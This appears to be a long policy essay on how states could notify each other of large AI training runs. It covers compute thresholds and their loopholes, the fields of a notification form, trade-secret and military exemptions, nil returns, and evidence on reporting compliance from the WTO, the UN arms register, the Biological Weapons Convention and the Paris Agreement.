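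Counting compute is not enough, though, because a little later training can improve a model a lot. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that training a model to reason at length can improve it significantly while using very little extra compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the compute of the first phase. For the 3.6 × 10²⁵ run, that is less than 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, far too little to show up within a 30% margin of error. A developer should therefore also file an update when its own tests find a serious new ability, however little compute produced it.

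Covering models that start below the threshold requires other criteria. McKernon and colleagues would set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields, such as biology and cyberattacks, or shown to make work in those fields easier. They would also require registration above 10¹⁴ training tokens or 10¹² active parameters. Several thresholds are harder to evade than one, but governments must negotiate and update each of them.

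The EU rules have another gap when one company modifies another's model. According to the Commission's FAQ, the second company becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could apparently use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve that model without notifying anyone, but would have to give notice if it used the same amount to train a new model. The EU could fix this simply by requiring notice of any modification that would exceed the threshold by itself.

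In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. A model with 30 billion parameters might train on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the answers takes 8 × 10²³, which together come to about a quarter of the EU threshold. Yet the small model benefits from the run that trained the large model, which was more than three times as large as that threshold.

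When a small model is trained on a large model's answers, the Commission counts the compute used to generate those answers but not the compute used to train the large model. Including the latter would require notification of huge numbers of small models, many of them harmless. A developer that trained its model on answers from a rival's chatbot also wouldn't know how much compute the rival had used. It would be simpler to have developers list the distilled versions of a notified model in that model's entry, and to let other governments ask about a small model that looks surprisingly capable.

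**Divided projects.** A developer might train three specialised models in three countries, using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each, and then merge their weights. No single run reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, but together they use 1.8 × 10²⁵. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count their combined compute. A developer could also spread one run across several sites. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* observes that reinforcement learning suits this because the chips need to exchange updates less often.

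An agreement could count two runs together if one starts from the other's weights, if the developer combines their weights, or if one generates private training data for the other. The developer's home government would report the total, and each country that hosts a site would report its share under the same project number. If the shares did not add up to the total, the other parties could ask about the difference.

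Under this rule, a company that keeps improving one model will eventually pass any threshold. That is tolerable if the company can update a single entry for the whole model family, as McKernon and colleagues recommend, instead of filing a new form for every version.

A model can also give better answers if it spends more compute on each question. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute-threshold regime imposes any duty based on this computation, known as inference. Notification of training runs would leave the same gap. To close it, governments would need companies to report how they use their largest data centres, a step Belfield proposes for later. Those reports would reveal much more about a company's business than a notice of one run.

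Compute can still serve as a trigger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that the EU has other ways to identify a model with systemic risk, and peer review could work similarly. The threshold would determine who must file, and parties could still ask about any model that worried them.

### What the form would contain

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides information by recipient. Only governments would see details of current and upcoming training runs. Risk assessments, incidents and safety measures would also be shared with other developers and independent experts. An international form must also distinguish the developer's own government from foreign ones. The version below is one way to do this.

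| Field | Home government | Other parties | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, owners, contact person | Name | Name, after release |
| Site | Address, operator, type and number of chips | Country of each site and its share of the run | Countries, after release |
| Dates | Planned start and end of each phase | Month of start and end | Year |
| Planned compute | Two significant figures and the method used | A range, such as 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP | Yearly number of runs in each range |
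| Purpose | Intended uses and customers | Civilian, military or both | Nothing |
| Related runs | Earlier, merged and distilled models | Project numbers | Nothing |
| Safety tests planned | Abilities to test, methods, dates, and results that would stop the run | Subjects, dates and names of outside testers | Whether tests took place, after release |
| Withheld information | Fields withheld and reasons | Fields withheld | Number of forms with withheld fields |

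The home government needs the number of chips so that it can make both compute estimates and compare them. Suppose a developer declares 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that will occupy 100,000 chips for 60 days. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer may plan to use most of the chips for something else, but officials should ask about the difference.

Reports need to name the countries where a run takes place so that other parties can match the reports on a divided run, but they can omit street addresses, which would be useful to spies and saboteurs.

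The purpose field is the least reliable. A general-purpose model can both write advertisements and plan a military operation, and a government can easily describe the model's purpose in harmless terms. A tick box is enough for peers because a longer description would be no easier to check.

The safety field is useful because it records promised test dates, so other governments can later ask whether the tests took place. The form should not ask for full details of dangerous findings, since a description of how a model helped somebody design a pathogen could itself be dangerous.

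McKernon and colleagues would also collect the number of parameters, the type and origin of the training data, an outline of the model's architecture and a description of its security. A home government may want all of that, but its peers don't need it. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It goes much further, requiring every report to include all of the training code. To protect that material, the international agency would keep declared runs secret even from other parties unless it found a violation. Only the agency could then examine a declaration, so peer review could not work.

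### Trade secrets

The main objection to notification is that it would reveal commercial secrets. A company may reasonably dislike a rule that sends its plans to foreign governments, some of which own or support its competitors. From a run's dates and compute, a rival could estimate when to expect a new model and how much its developer is spending.

A training run's total compute reveals little about how the model works. A total of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could mean 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens. It doesn't reveal what is in the data or which training methods the company has invented. If the company reported a range and a month instead of exact figures, a competitor would learn little that it could not guess from the company's previous releases.

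Kolt and colleagues propose a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. Governments could apply the same rule to each other, so that a party with overdue notifications would lose access to everyone else's. That would give states with large AI industries a reason to file on time. But a state with no large runs could get access by filing only nil returns, and could then pass on whatever it read. This is another reason to use ranges in the form, since they limit the harm from a leak.

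When states can choose how much to publish, they may publish less over time, as happened under the Arms Trade Treaty. Its parties report their arms exports and imports every year. They can leave out commercially sensitive or national security information, or share the whole report only with other parties. Only a couple of the roughly 50 reports for 2015, the first year, were restricted to other parties, but by the early 2020s about a third were.

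Other parties can still read the restricted reports, so peer questioning could survive a similar trend in AI, but researchers and journalists, who often have the time to find mistakes, can't read them. Some of these governments might not have reported at all without the option of secrecy, in which case the restriction has done more good than harm. An AI agreement could get some of both benefits by letting states withhold particular fields but making the public column compulsory. The arms treaty's recommended form already includes a question about whether the state has withheld sensitive data, so readers can at least tell that something is missing.

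### Military runs

Military secrecy is harder to accommodate. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, as Verfassungsblog quotes it, excludes AI systems that companies or governments market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells a model to the public and also licenses it to an army still has to notify the Commission if the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A defence ministry that trains a model for itself does not have to notify, and probably wouldn't have to even without the exclusion, because it never puts the model on the market.

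The reason for the exclusion does not rule out an international agreement. According to recital 24 of the Act, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* page, defence is partly a matter for public international law, which is the more appropriate framework for regulating military AI. An agreement between states to notify each other of training runs would be part of that framework.

There is also a precedent for including military activity. More than 140 states have joined the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, a political commitment dating from 2002. Members are supposed to notify one another before they launch a ballistic missile or a space rocket. Each notice gives the general class of missile or rocket, the launch period, the launch area and the planned direction. Members do not have to explain what the test is for or how well the missile performs. Austria's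 foreign ministry passes the notices to the other members, and the public does not see them.

The Code's record is mixed. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined it. Russia suspended its notices in 2008 and complained that other members, especially the United States, were not sending theirs. Still, rivals have often given each other this kind of notice when they would share little else. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other at least three days' warning of ballistic missile tests. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would continue to notify Washington of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. China gave the United States some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, although it was not a member of the Code.

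A defence ministry has more to gain from announcing a missile launch than from announcing a training run. Radars and satellites will probably detect the launch anyway, and another state might mistake an unannounced one for an attack, so announcing it gives away little and makes the launching state safer. A training run causes no such alarm and is easier to hide.

The Hague Code suggests a better compromise than a complete exemption. For a military run, a government could report only the country, the month and the compute range, and mark the run as military. Its rivals would learn that the run existed and roughly how large it was, but not which agency was responsible or what it hoped to build. Some governments would refuse even that, but they would have to refuse openly. Under an exemption like the EU's, nobody can tell a state that is hiding a military run from one that has none.

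### Would notice speed up a race?

A government that learns of a rival's large training run may decide to start a larger one. No notification system for AI has existed long enough to test this worry, and the history of other weapons gives some support to the opposite worry, that governments build more when they don't know what a rival has. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States expanded its own missile force. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the politicians had feared. Accurate reports, if believed, would have weakened the case for that expansion.

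Accurate reports could also show that a rival is ahead. Thirty days' notice is too short for a government to build a data centre or obtain 100,000 chips in response, so it could only reassign chips it already had. Over several years, though, the notices would show how quickly a rival's runs were growing, and officials who wanted a larger budget would quote them. Keeping the compute ranges broad would make the figures less useful for that purpose, but also less reassuring when the rival's runs were small.

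## Why should a party with nothing to report file a nil return?

Most parties to an agreement on training runs would have nothing to report in most periods, because few countries have companies that train very large models. Requiring nil returns helps distinguish these parties from those that have forgotten to report a run or are hiding one.

| What happened | What arrives without a nil-return duty | What arrives with one |
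|---|---|---|
| No run took place | Nothing | Nil return |
| The government never checked | Nothing | Nothing: missed duty |
| An official forgot to report a run | Nothing | Nothing: missed duty |
| The government hid a run by staying silent | Nothing | Nothing: missed duty |
| The government hid a run by lying | Nothing, since silence is enough | False nil return |

Suppose 100 countries join, eight have reportable runs, and two of those eight don't report theirs. Without nil returns, the secretariat receives nothing from 94 countries and can't tell which two have unreported runs. If 83 of the 92 countries with no reportable runs file nil returns, only 11 countries are left, and the secretariat can telephone all of them. If only 30 of the 92 file, 64 are left. Nil returns are therefore useful only if most of the countries with nothing to report file them.

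Without nil returns, a missing report could mean that nothing changed or that a party failed to report a change. The WTO's agreement on services has this problem. Members must report, at least once a year, new or changed rules that significantly affect the services trade they have agreed to open, but the clause does not require them to state that nothing changed. Kwa and Lunenborg (2019), in *Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO*, counted two such reports from the United States since 1995 and 122 from Albania. They argue that the United States must have changed its rules more often than that, which is surely right, but the record does not show in which years it had no changes to report.

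### Would silence give a guilty party away?

There is an economic argument that a nil-return rule should be unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods and buyers who do not. If sellers can prove their goods are good, buyers should wonder why any seller would keep quiet.

Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, with each level equally common, and sellers can stay silent but cannot lie. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume the average, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 then gain by revealing it. That leaves 1, 2 and 3 among the silent, so buyers lower their guess to 2, and sellers with a 3 reveal it too. The guess falls to 1.5 and sellers with a 2 reveal it. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so buyers can treat silence as proof of the worst quality. Economists call this process unravelling.

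Applied to training runs, the argument predicts that a country with no large runs would volunteer that fact to avoid suspicion. Countries with small runs would follow, until only the one with the most to hide was silent. This requires several conditions:

- Other parties know that the silent government has the information. A government that has never asked its companies about their runs has nothing to reveal.
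- Filing costs almost nothing. A small foreign ministry may prefer a little suspicion to another form.
- Governments cannot lie. Buyers can test a product or sue the seller, but another government cannot easily test a nil return.
- Everyone agrees on what counts as good news. A government may want its rivals to think that it is further ahead than it is. Israel has for decades neither confirmed nor denied that it has nuclear weapons, partly because the uncertainty is useful to it.
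- Readers notice silence and assume the worst.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last condition in a laboratory game designed to satisfy the others. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or said nothing, but could not show a false number. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. According to the theory, receivers should treat silence as a 1, and every sender with a higher number should reveal it.

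Senders revealed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

The unravelling stops if receivers are even slightly too trusting. If senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the hidden numbers average 1.5. But if receivers guess that they average 2.5, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it and a sender with a 3 does better by revealing it, so neither has a reason to change until receivers become more suspicious.

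Governments may be warier than laboratory volunteers, especially when they employ intelligence analysts to study a rival. But they would get little of the feedback that helps people learn. A receiver in a game can find out the number within a minute, whereas a government might not find out for years, if ever, what a country that filed nothing had been training. Governments could also make the opposite mistake and suspect a country that didn't file only because it was short of staff.

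Policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means, according to VoxEU. A nil-return rule helps governments interpret silence too. Because every party must file, governments know that a silent party had a duty to do so, although they still have to find out why it didn't.

### The WTO's missing nil notifications

At the WTO's Goods Council in May 2026, the United States complained that some members had failed for decades to file notifications, many of which could have been simple nil statements. Its list of missing filings, attached to the WTO's *Proposed Agenda* (2026), has seven entries each for the Central African Republic and Guinea-Bissau. Several of these entries concern a country's laws against dumped imports (goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices) or subsidised ones, and a country without such laws only has to say that it has none.

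The United States also welcomed progress by Botswana and Côte d'Ivoire. Botswana does not appear on the list, and Côte d'Ivoire has a single entry, for a checklist on how its customs service values goods. Even countries with small trade ministries can evidently report after a long silence.

A nil statement may be short, but an official first has to work out that it is due. Kwa and Lunenborg cite a 1996 WTO count of 175 notification duties or procedures for trade in goods, 26 of them recurring. The handbook explaining them ran to 821 pages in 18 booklets. A single agreement on training runs would be far simpler, but it would add to the work of officials who already have all those other forms to fill in.

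The WTO has a sensible way to reduce repeated nil returns. Members must report every six months on their actions against dumped imports under one agreement and against subsidised imports under another. A member can instead file a one-time notification under each agreement if it has no authority able to investigate such imports, has never taken action against them and does not expect to. It then owes no half-yearly reports until its situation changes, so over ten years without a change it would file two notifications instead of 40 nil returns.

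A one-time statement works for anti-dumping because a country can hardly impose duties without first setting up an authority. That usually requires a public law, so the change is slow and visible. For training runs, the nearest equivalent is a lack of AI chips and of companies that use large numbers of them. That can change much faster, because a company can rent chips abroad without building anything at home.

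### How the UN arms register lost its nil reports

The best evidence on nil returns comes from the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in December 1991 after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The register is voluntary and asks governments to report their imports and exports in seven categories of weapons, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships.

In 2000, a group of government experts recommended a simplified form for nil reports and regional workshops to encourage participation. Reporting to the Register peaked the following year, with 126 reports according to Inter Press Service's *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014). Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin (2022), in *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*, give 124 and say that nil reports made up 59% of the average year's submissions between 2000 and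 2003. At that rate, only about 50 of the countries that reported in 2001 had any weapons transfers to declare, and the high participation depended on the others. The form and the workshops were introduced together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Later the nil reports largely stopped. The table below uses totals and percentages that another expert group gave the United Nations (2016). The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

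| Year | All reports | Nil share | Nil reports | Reports of transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 113 | 53% | 60 | 53 |
| 2012 | 52 | 25% | 13 | 39 |
| 2013 | 69 | 34% | 23 | 46 |
| 2014 | 59 | 31% | 18 | 41 |
| 2015 | 54 | 26% | 14 | 40 |

Between 2007 and 2015, the number of reports submitted to the Register each year fell by 59, and nil reports accounted for about 46 of that drop. Countries that traded weapons mostly kept filing. According to Holtom and colleagues, only 10% of submissions were nil by 2020.

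Few governments objected to the Register in principle, and none had voted against a General Assembly resolution on it. But of the 163 that voted for such a resolution in 2011 or 2013, 69 filed no report between 2011 and 2015, and 39 of these had reported at least once in the previous six years. Of the 96 co-sponsors of the 2011 resolution, 24 filed nothing. Reporting fell most steeply in some of the regions with the fewest arms exporters. In Africa, the number of countries reporting fell from 17 in 2001 to zero in 2015.

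Experts who reviewed the Register in 2022 blamed a shortage of staff to collect the data, too many other reporting duties and a UN office with little capacity to follow up with governments. They also found that many governments saw little connection between the Register and their security concerns, such as terrorism and organised crime. An AI agreement could easily have the same problem. A government with no large data centres may care a great deal about AI's effect on jobs or elections and very little about who trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

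The missing nil reports had little effect on the count of tanks sold, but they made it harder to check sellers' reports against buyers'. The Register still covered an estimated 90% of the international arms trade by 2016, because the largest exporters continued to report. For 2012, however, exporters declared 760 battle tanks and importers only 446, according to Inter Press Service. A nil report from an importer would have contradicted an exporter's claim and given others a reason to ask about it. When an importer filed nothing, others couldn't tell whether it disputed the claim. The same would hold for a training run split between countries, if one government reported that part of it took place in another.

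The 2016 experts tried to revive nil reporting with a rolling nil return, which a country can file once for up to three years if it has no plans to acquire the listed weapons. The UN still offers this option. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the UN disarmament office's annual request for reports, cites a resolution that asks countries to report by 31 May, with nil or rolling nil returns where appropriate. Reporting did not recover quickly after the option was introduced. A study of the reports for 2017 by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that reporting had dropped to barely 25% of UN members.

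Participation has since improved somewhat. The Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat counts 72 Register reports for 2025, or 37% of UN members. Counts vary with the method and with late filing. Holtom and colleagues had only 37 reports for 2021 when the experts met in mid-2022, but the Secretariat's later figure for that year is 65. A list of missing reports published soon after the deadline can make a regime look worse than it is.

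Part of the recovery probably comes from a change that saved governments work. Since 2021, parties to the arms treaty have been able to let its secretariat pass their annual report on to the Register. For 2025, 41 of the 70 countries that had filed a treaty report did so. Some of them would have filed with the Register anyway. When Holtom and colleagues checked the first year, 11 of the 18 countries that used the option had already filed with the Register. The other seven reports were additional, which is a good result given that governments only had to tick a box. An AI agreement could likewise let a government reuse a notice that it had received under its own law.

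### What the returns would cost

If 150 countries joined and each filed twice a year, the secretariat would receive 300 forms a year, most of them nil. Reading them would take little time. Governments would have more work to do, because an honest nil return requires somebody to check that there is nothing to report.

A country with few AI chips can quickly check whether it has anything to report. A developer would need about 1,600 of the chips in the earlier examples to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. A government that knows of only 200 such chips on its territory can rule out a whole run there without asking how they were used. It would still have to ask whether local companies had rented chips abroad and whether a local data centre had hosted part of a larger run. A nil return should cover all three points, because a country with no large data centre could still be home to a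 developer that trains large models elsewhere.

The bigger danger is that nil returns become a habit. An official may copy last year's form without asking anyone, and the result looks like a careful answer. To prevent this, the form could include a line for the government to state how it knows, for example from a register of data centres or written statements from companies. Each year, the secretariat could then ask a random 5% of the countries that filed nil returns to show these records. A country that filed one every year would have about a 40% chance of being selected at least once in ten years, which might be enough to make officials keep the records. The records would show whether anybody had checked for training runs, though they would not prove that there had been none.

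False nil returns are harder to deal with. In the example with 100 parties, the two governments that hide runs would have good reason to file false nil returns, because silence would draw attention. The secretariat would then have 85 nil returns, two of them false, and nine empty files, all belonging to careless governments. Officials could spend months chasing those nine while the two governments hiding runs appeared to have a perfect record. A published list of late filers would make the two look more trustworthy than the nine.

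That is a serious weakness, and no change to the form can remove it. Nil returns mainly help against neglect. They may also deter some concealment, because a party hiding a run would need somebody to write and sign a false statement instead of just staying silent. Requiring a named senior official to sign would make a false statement harder to arrange, at least in countries where officials can refuse or later talk to the press, but would probably do little in a dictatorship.

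### Who should file them?

An agreement could put the duty on every party, on countries with large computing clusters, or on individual developers.

| Who files | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every party | Any silence is a missed duty | Many forms from countries with little reason to care |
| Countries with large clusters | Far fewer forms | Somebody must decide which countries qualify |
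| Developers that have once crossed the threshold | Gives governments a basis for their own returns | Misses a developer's first large run |

Requiring every party to file is the simplest rule, but the Register's history suggests that compliance would decline over time. If 60 countries with no AI industry stopped filing, their names would fill the list of missing returns, and readers would soon stop checking it. A government with something to hide could then skip its return with less risk of being noticed.

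Limiting the duty to file to countries with large clusters would mean fewer countries had to file. But if each government decides for itself whether it qualifies, a silent country may again either have no large clusters or have failed to report them. The secretariat could avoid this by publishing a yearly list of countries that must file, based on public information about data centres and chip sales. The list would sometimes omit a country with a secret facility, so other parties should be able to propose additions.

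National law should require developers to file nil returns, as the American draft does with its "affirmation of no applicable activities". To learn of a new company's first large run, the government needs another source, such as reports from the companies that rent out chips.

These duties work best together. Every country could file a nil statement when it joins and renew it every two years. Those on the secretariat's list could file every six months, after collecting statements from their developers. The two-year statement should lapse early if a large cluster opens or the parties lower the compute threshold. If the threshold fell to 10²⁴ FLOP, for instance, about 160 of the same chips could complete a reportable run in six months, so the country with 200 could no longer rule one out by counting its chips.

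## How often do states fail to send required reports?

States often fail to send required reports, even when they owe only one every two years. More than half of the WTO's members had not reported their subsidies 16 months after the latest deadline. Participation is higher under the treaties on biological weapons and climate change, but dozens of countries still don't report under either.

### The WTO's missing subsidy notifications

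Article 25 of the WTO's subsidies agreement requires members to report every subsidy they give to particular companies, industries or regions. They must state each subsidy's form (such as a grant, loan or tax break), amount, purpose and duration, and provide statistics that let others assess its effect on trade. A member that gives no such subsidies must say so in writing. The agreement sets a deadline of 30 June each year, but in practice members owe a full notification only every two years. Kwa and Lunenborg trace this arrangement to a 2001 understanding, which the subsidies committee extended indefinitely in 2005.

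In April 2026, 100 of the WTO's 166 members had not sent the subsidy notification due in June 2025. By 30 October the number had fallen to 93, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). Williams's *WTO Disappointed in Members Ignoring Requests to Report Their Subsidies* quotes the figures the committee's chair gave in October 2016.

| Notification due | Date of count | Time since deadline | Members missing |
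|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | April 2026 | 10 months | 100 |
| June 2025 | October 2026 | 16 months | 93 |
| June 2023 | April 2026 | 34 months | 78 |
| June 2021 | April 2026 | 58 months | 80 |
| June 2015 | October 2016 | 16 months | 89 |
| June 2013 | October 2016 | 40 months | 63 |

The share of WTO members with missing reports has barely changed in ten years. It was 54% in October 2016 (89 of 164 members) and 56% in the more recent October count. Both counts came 16 months after the deadline, so comparing them is fairer than using the April 2026 count, when 100 were missing but members had had six months less to file.

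Members that miss the deadline seem less likely to catch up than they used to be. In 2016, 63 members still owed a notification that was 40 months late. In April 2026, 80 still owed one that was 58 months late. The pandemic may have disrupted the 2021 notifications, but it can hardly explain why 78 members still owed the ones due in 2023.

The committee's chair also reported in October 2026 that the share of members that submitted a notification, including nil notifications, fell from 77% for 1995 to 44% for 2025. These figures probably exaggerate the decline, because members have had three decades to send in late notifications for 1995. Measured at the same 16-month delay, the rate was already down to 46% in 2016.

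Even the 44% figure overstates the reporting rate among members outside the European Union. The EU files on behalf of its 27 member states, and the WTO counts each of them, as well as the EU itself, as a member. If all 28 are among the 73 members that have reported, only 45 of the other 138 have done so, or about a third.

Reporting has not started much better under the WTO's newest agreement, which bans some fishing subsidies. The agreement took effect on 15 September 2025, after two thirds of members accepted it. The WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026) reports that 28 members had sent notifications by late October 2026. That is at most about a third of the members bound by the agreement, even if the EU counts only once. Members had a year to describe their fisheries rules, but the October review covered descriptions from only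 Albania, Costa Rica and Switzerland.

### What an average hides

The WTO's average rate for all regular notifications on goods is much higher, at 77.6% in 2024 and 78.7% by the end of 2025. But a high average can include a very low rate for the reports that members find hardest to produce or most revealing.

Suppose there are 26 regular reporting duties of equal weight, as in the WTO's 1996 count, and members meet the subsidy duty 44% of the time and each of the others 80% of the time. The average compliance rate is then 78.6%. If every member stopped reporting subsidies, the average would fall only to 76.9%.

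Some of the other duties take much less work. The customs valuation agreement, which governs how officials value imported goods, requires members to submit their customs laws and answer a checklist about them. Nineteen members have still not submitted their laws and 40 have not answered the checklist, according to the WTO's *Members review customs valuation notifications, launch new work on preshipment inspection* (2026). Those are 14% and 29% of the membership if the EU counts as one member, as it does in the same committee's figures on a related agreement.

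A customs law is already public, whereas somebody has to collect subsidy figures from many ministries and regional governments. Subsidy figures are also more useful to a rival, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in reporting comes from effort and how much from secrecy. The gap between the two customs reporting requirements is better evidence about effort, because the checklist should reveal little that isn't in the law. But an official has to write the checklist answers, and twice as many members have failed to send the checklist as have failed to send the law. This suggests that a modest amount of extra work can deter many governments from reporting.

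In November 2026, WTO members asked the organisation's staff for a new annual report on notifications in goods trade. It will combine information on 92 requirements from 18 WTO bodies and analyse both submission rates and timeliness, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). The report will be most useful if it gives a separate rate for each requirement. Separate rates would also be more useful under an AI agreement, because a single compliance rate could combine "nothing to report" submissions from countries without data centres with notices of the largest training runs.

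### Rich members have gaps too

In 2019, Kwa and Lunenborg found that no WTO member had met all of its notification duties. They wrote for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, and opposed a proposal by the United States and others to penalise members that report late. This gave them a motive to look for gaps in rich countries' records, but they took their figures from the WTO's own lists.

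The United States had no reply on file to the yearly questionnaire on import licences for 2001 to 2005 or for 2007. Japan had missed four years and Canada six. The EU had answered every year, but it sent no reports of changes to its rules on services between 2000 and 2012.

The same governments were much better at reporting their farm subsidies. By February 2019, the United States and Australia had each submitted 96% of the main reports they owed on domestic farm support, the EU 91% and Canada 87%. Of all the members that owed this report, only 17 had sent every one due, and 31 had never sent any.

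Members' reporting was worst for quantitative restrictions, which ban or limit imports or exports of a product. Members had to report theirs by September 2012 and every two years after that. By April 2017, only 32 had ever reported, and three had reported in all three periods. Kwa and Lunenborg suspect that many of the others had restrictions to report, because they belonged to treaties that require limits on trade in endangered species, hazardous waste or chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

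Many of the reports that did arrive were hard to use. Twenty of the 32 left out some or all of the tariff codes, the numbers that identify products at customs, so an exporter might not be able to tell whether a restriction covered its goods. Thirteen members also failed to say which WTO rule allowed a total of 85 of their restrictions. These reports still count toward the submission rate. Similarly, a notice of a training run with no compute estimate would improve an AI agreement's submission rate but give other governments very little information.

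### Biological weapons reports

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check compliance. In 1986 its parties agreed instead to exchange information each year, as "confidence-building measures". The subjects the forms cover include high-security laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and defence research. The treaty's review conferences have only urged or called on parties to submit the forms, so the duty to report is weaker than the WTO's.

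Even so, more parties are reporting. In the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript of talks in Geneva, the head of the treaty's small support unit said that parties sent a record 113 reports in 2024. By mid-August 2025 he had received 102 reports for 2025, 14 more than at the same point the year before. CBW Events (2025), which follows the negotiations, lists 189 parties, so 54% had reported four months after the deadline, compared with 44% of WTO members after 16 months.

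Reporting has also improved over time. The number of parties that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, and the number reporting by the 15 April deadline rose from 39 to 67 over the same period. The support unit has held 55 training events for people from 145 parties since 2022. In March 2024 it opened a simpler online system for submitting reports.

The training probably helped, since it was aimed at countries that had asked for assistance or rarely reported. But the pandemic also drew governments' attention to biological threats, and some might have started reporting anyway. There is no similar group of untrained countries to compare them with.

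It is less clear how much the reports achieve. Only other parties could read about 65% of those submitted in 2025. At a 2024 workshop for the officials responsible for the reports, the support unit asked whether they read other countries' submissions. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 59% said they rarely or never did, and 7% said they did so regularly. *BWC Confidence Building Measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) also raises doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, and notes that few people analyse them.

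The forms are hard to change because the parties decide by consensus, and the last substantial revision was in 1991. The parties were still arguing in August 2026 over how to handle proposed changes, including a Russian one about military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A form for reporting AI training runs could go out of date much sooner.

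### Climate reports

The Paris Agreement required countries to send their first biennial transparency reports, covering their emissions and progress towards their climate targets, by 31 December 2024. Fewer than half of the roughly 195 parties met the deadline, and more than 100 had reported by the end of 2025. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose, which means many of the missing reports were not breaches.

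A climate reporting system therefore has two compliance rates. The rate for all parties measures how complete the world's information is, and the rate for parties with a firm deadline measures how well governments keep their promises. An AI agreement that excused small countries from some reports would need to publish both rates.

### Why don't the reports arrive?

Governments may fail to report because they lack staff, find the forms too complicated, don't want to share the information, or face no consequences for not reporting. Any of these could explain a missing report, but comparing different countries, different reporting duties and the results of offering assistance can help identify the cause.

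**Some states lack the staff to report.** The least developed countries have the lowest reporting rates at the WTO. Kwa and Lunenborg argue that workshops cannot raise these rates when a handful of officials handle all of a country's WTO business. At the biological weapons workshop, about half of the officials who answered said they spent two weeks or more preparing their report, which is a long time for someone who also handles several other treaties.

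But poverty can't explain every failure to report. In 2026 the WTO invited 33 members to a workshop on subsidy notifications. Fifteen were least developed countries. The other 18 had not sent a subsidy notification for at least four cycles in a row, and they included Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which could all afford the staff to prepare one.

Only nine of the 33 invited members had accepted by the end of October. The low number may reflect the demanding conditions as well as unwillingness. Each country had to nominate four officials for two places, all of them directly involved in preparing subsidy notifications, and commit to a project lasting about six months. A small trade ministry may not have four such people. The workshop also had room for only 30 participants, enough for two from each of 15 countries.

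If complicated forms are the main obstacle, training and simpler forms should increase reporting even when staff numbers stay the same. The fall in the number of countries that had never sent a biological weapons report fits this explanation. Officials at the workshop also gave answers that fit it, with 49% saying they needed guidance or substantial help. Staff turnover adds to the difficulty, since 42% had been doing the job for only one or two years.

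The WTO plans a webinar in early 2027 on using AI tools to prepare notifications. If these tools make the work much easier and a government still doesn't report, the complexity of notifications will be a less convincing explanation for the missing reports.

Some officials also have trouble getting the information they need to report. The support unit's head said that many countries give the responsible official no legal authority to demand it from other ministries or organisations. More staff and a shorter form would not help much with this problem.

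The clearest evidence of unwillingness comes from governments that have the information but don't send it. In April 2025 the United States missed the deadline for its annual greenhouse gas inventory under the UN climate convention, although the Environmental Protection Agency had already compiled one. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained the inventory through a freedom of information request and published it. A staff shortage or a complicated form can't explain why the government had not submitted it.

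WTO members have a motive not to report subsidies. Reporting a subsidy does not count as admitting that it breaks the rules, but the details can help a competitor build a case against it. Governments can also be selective about transparency. Kwa and Lunenborg note that the United States and other rich members resisted a 2017 proposal by four African cotton producers for more detail on farm support for cotton.

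Some governments may care less than others about reporting. In July 2017 a group of 47 rich and developing WTO members complained that compliance with notification duties was often unsatisfactory. Wolfe observes in *Is World Trade Organization Information Good Enough?* that not all developing countries consider this a serious problem.

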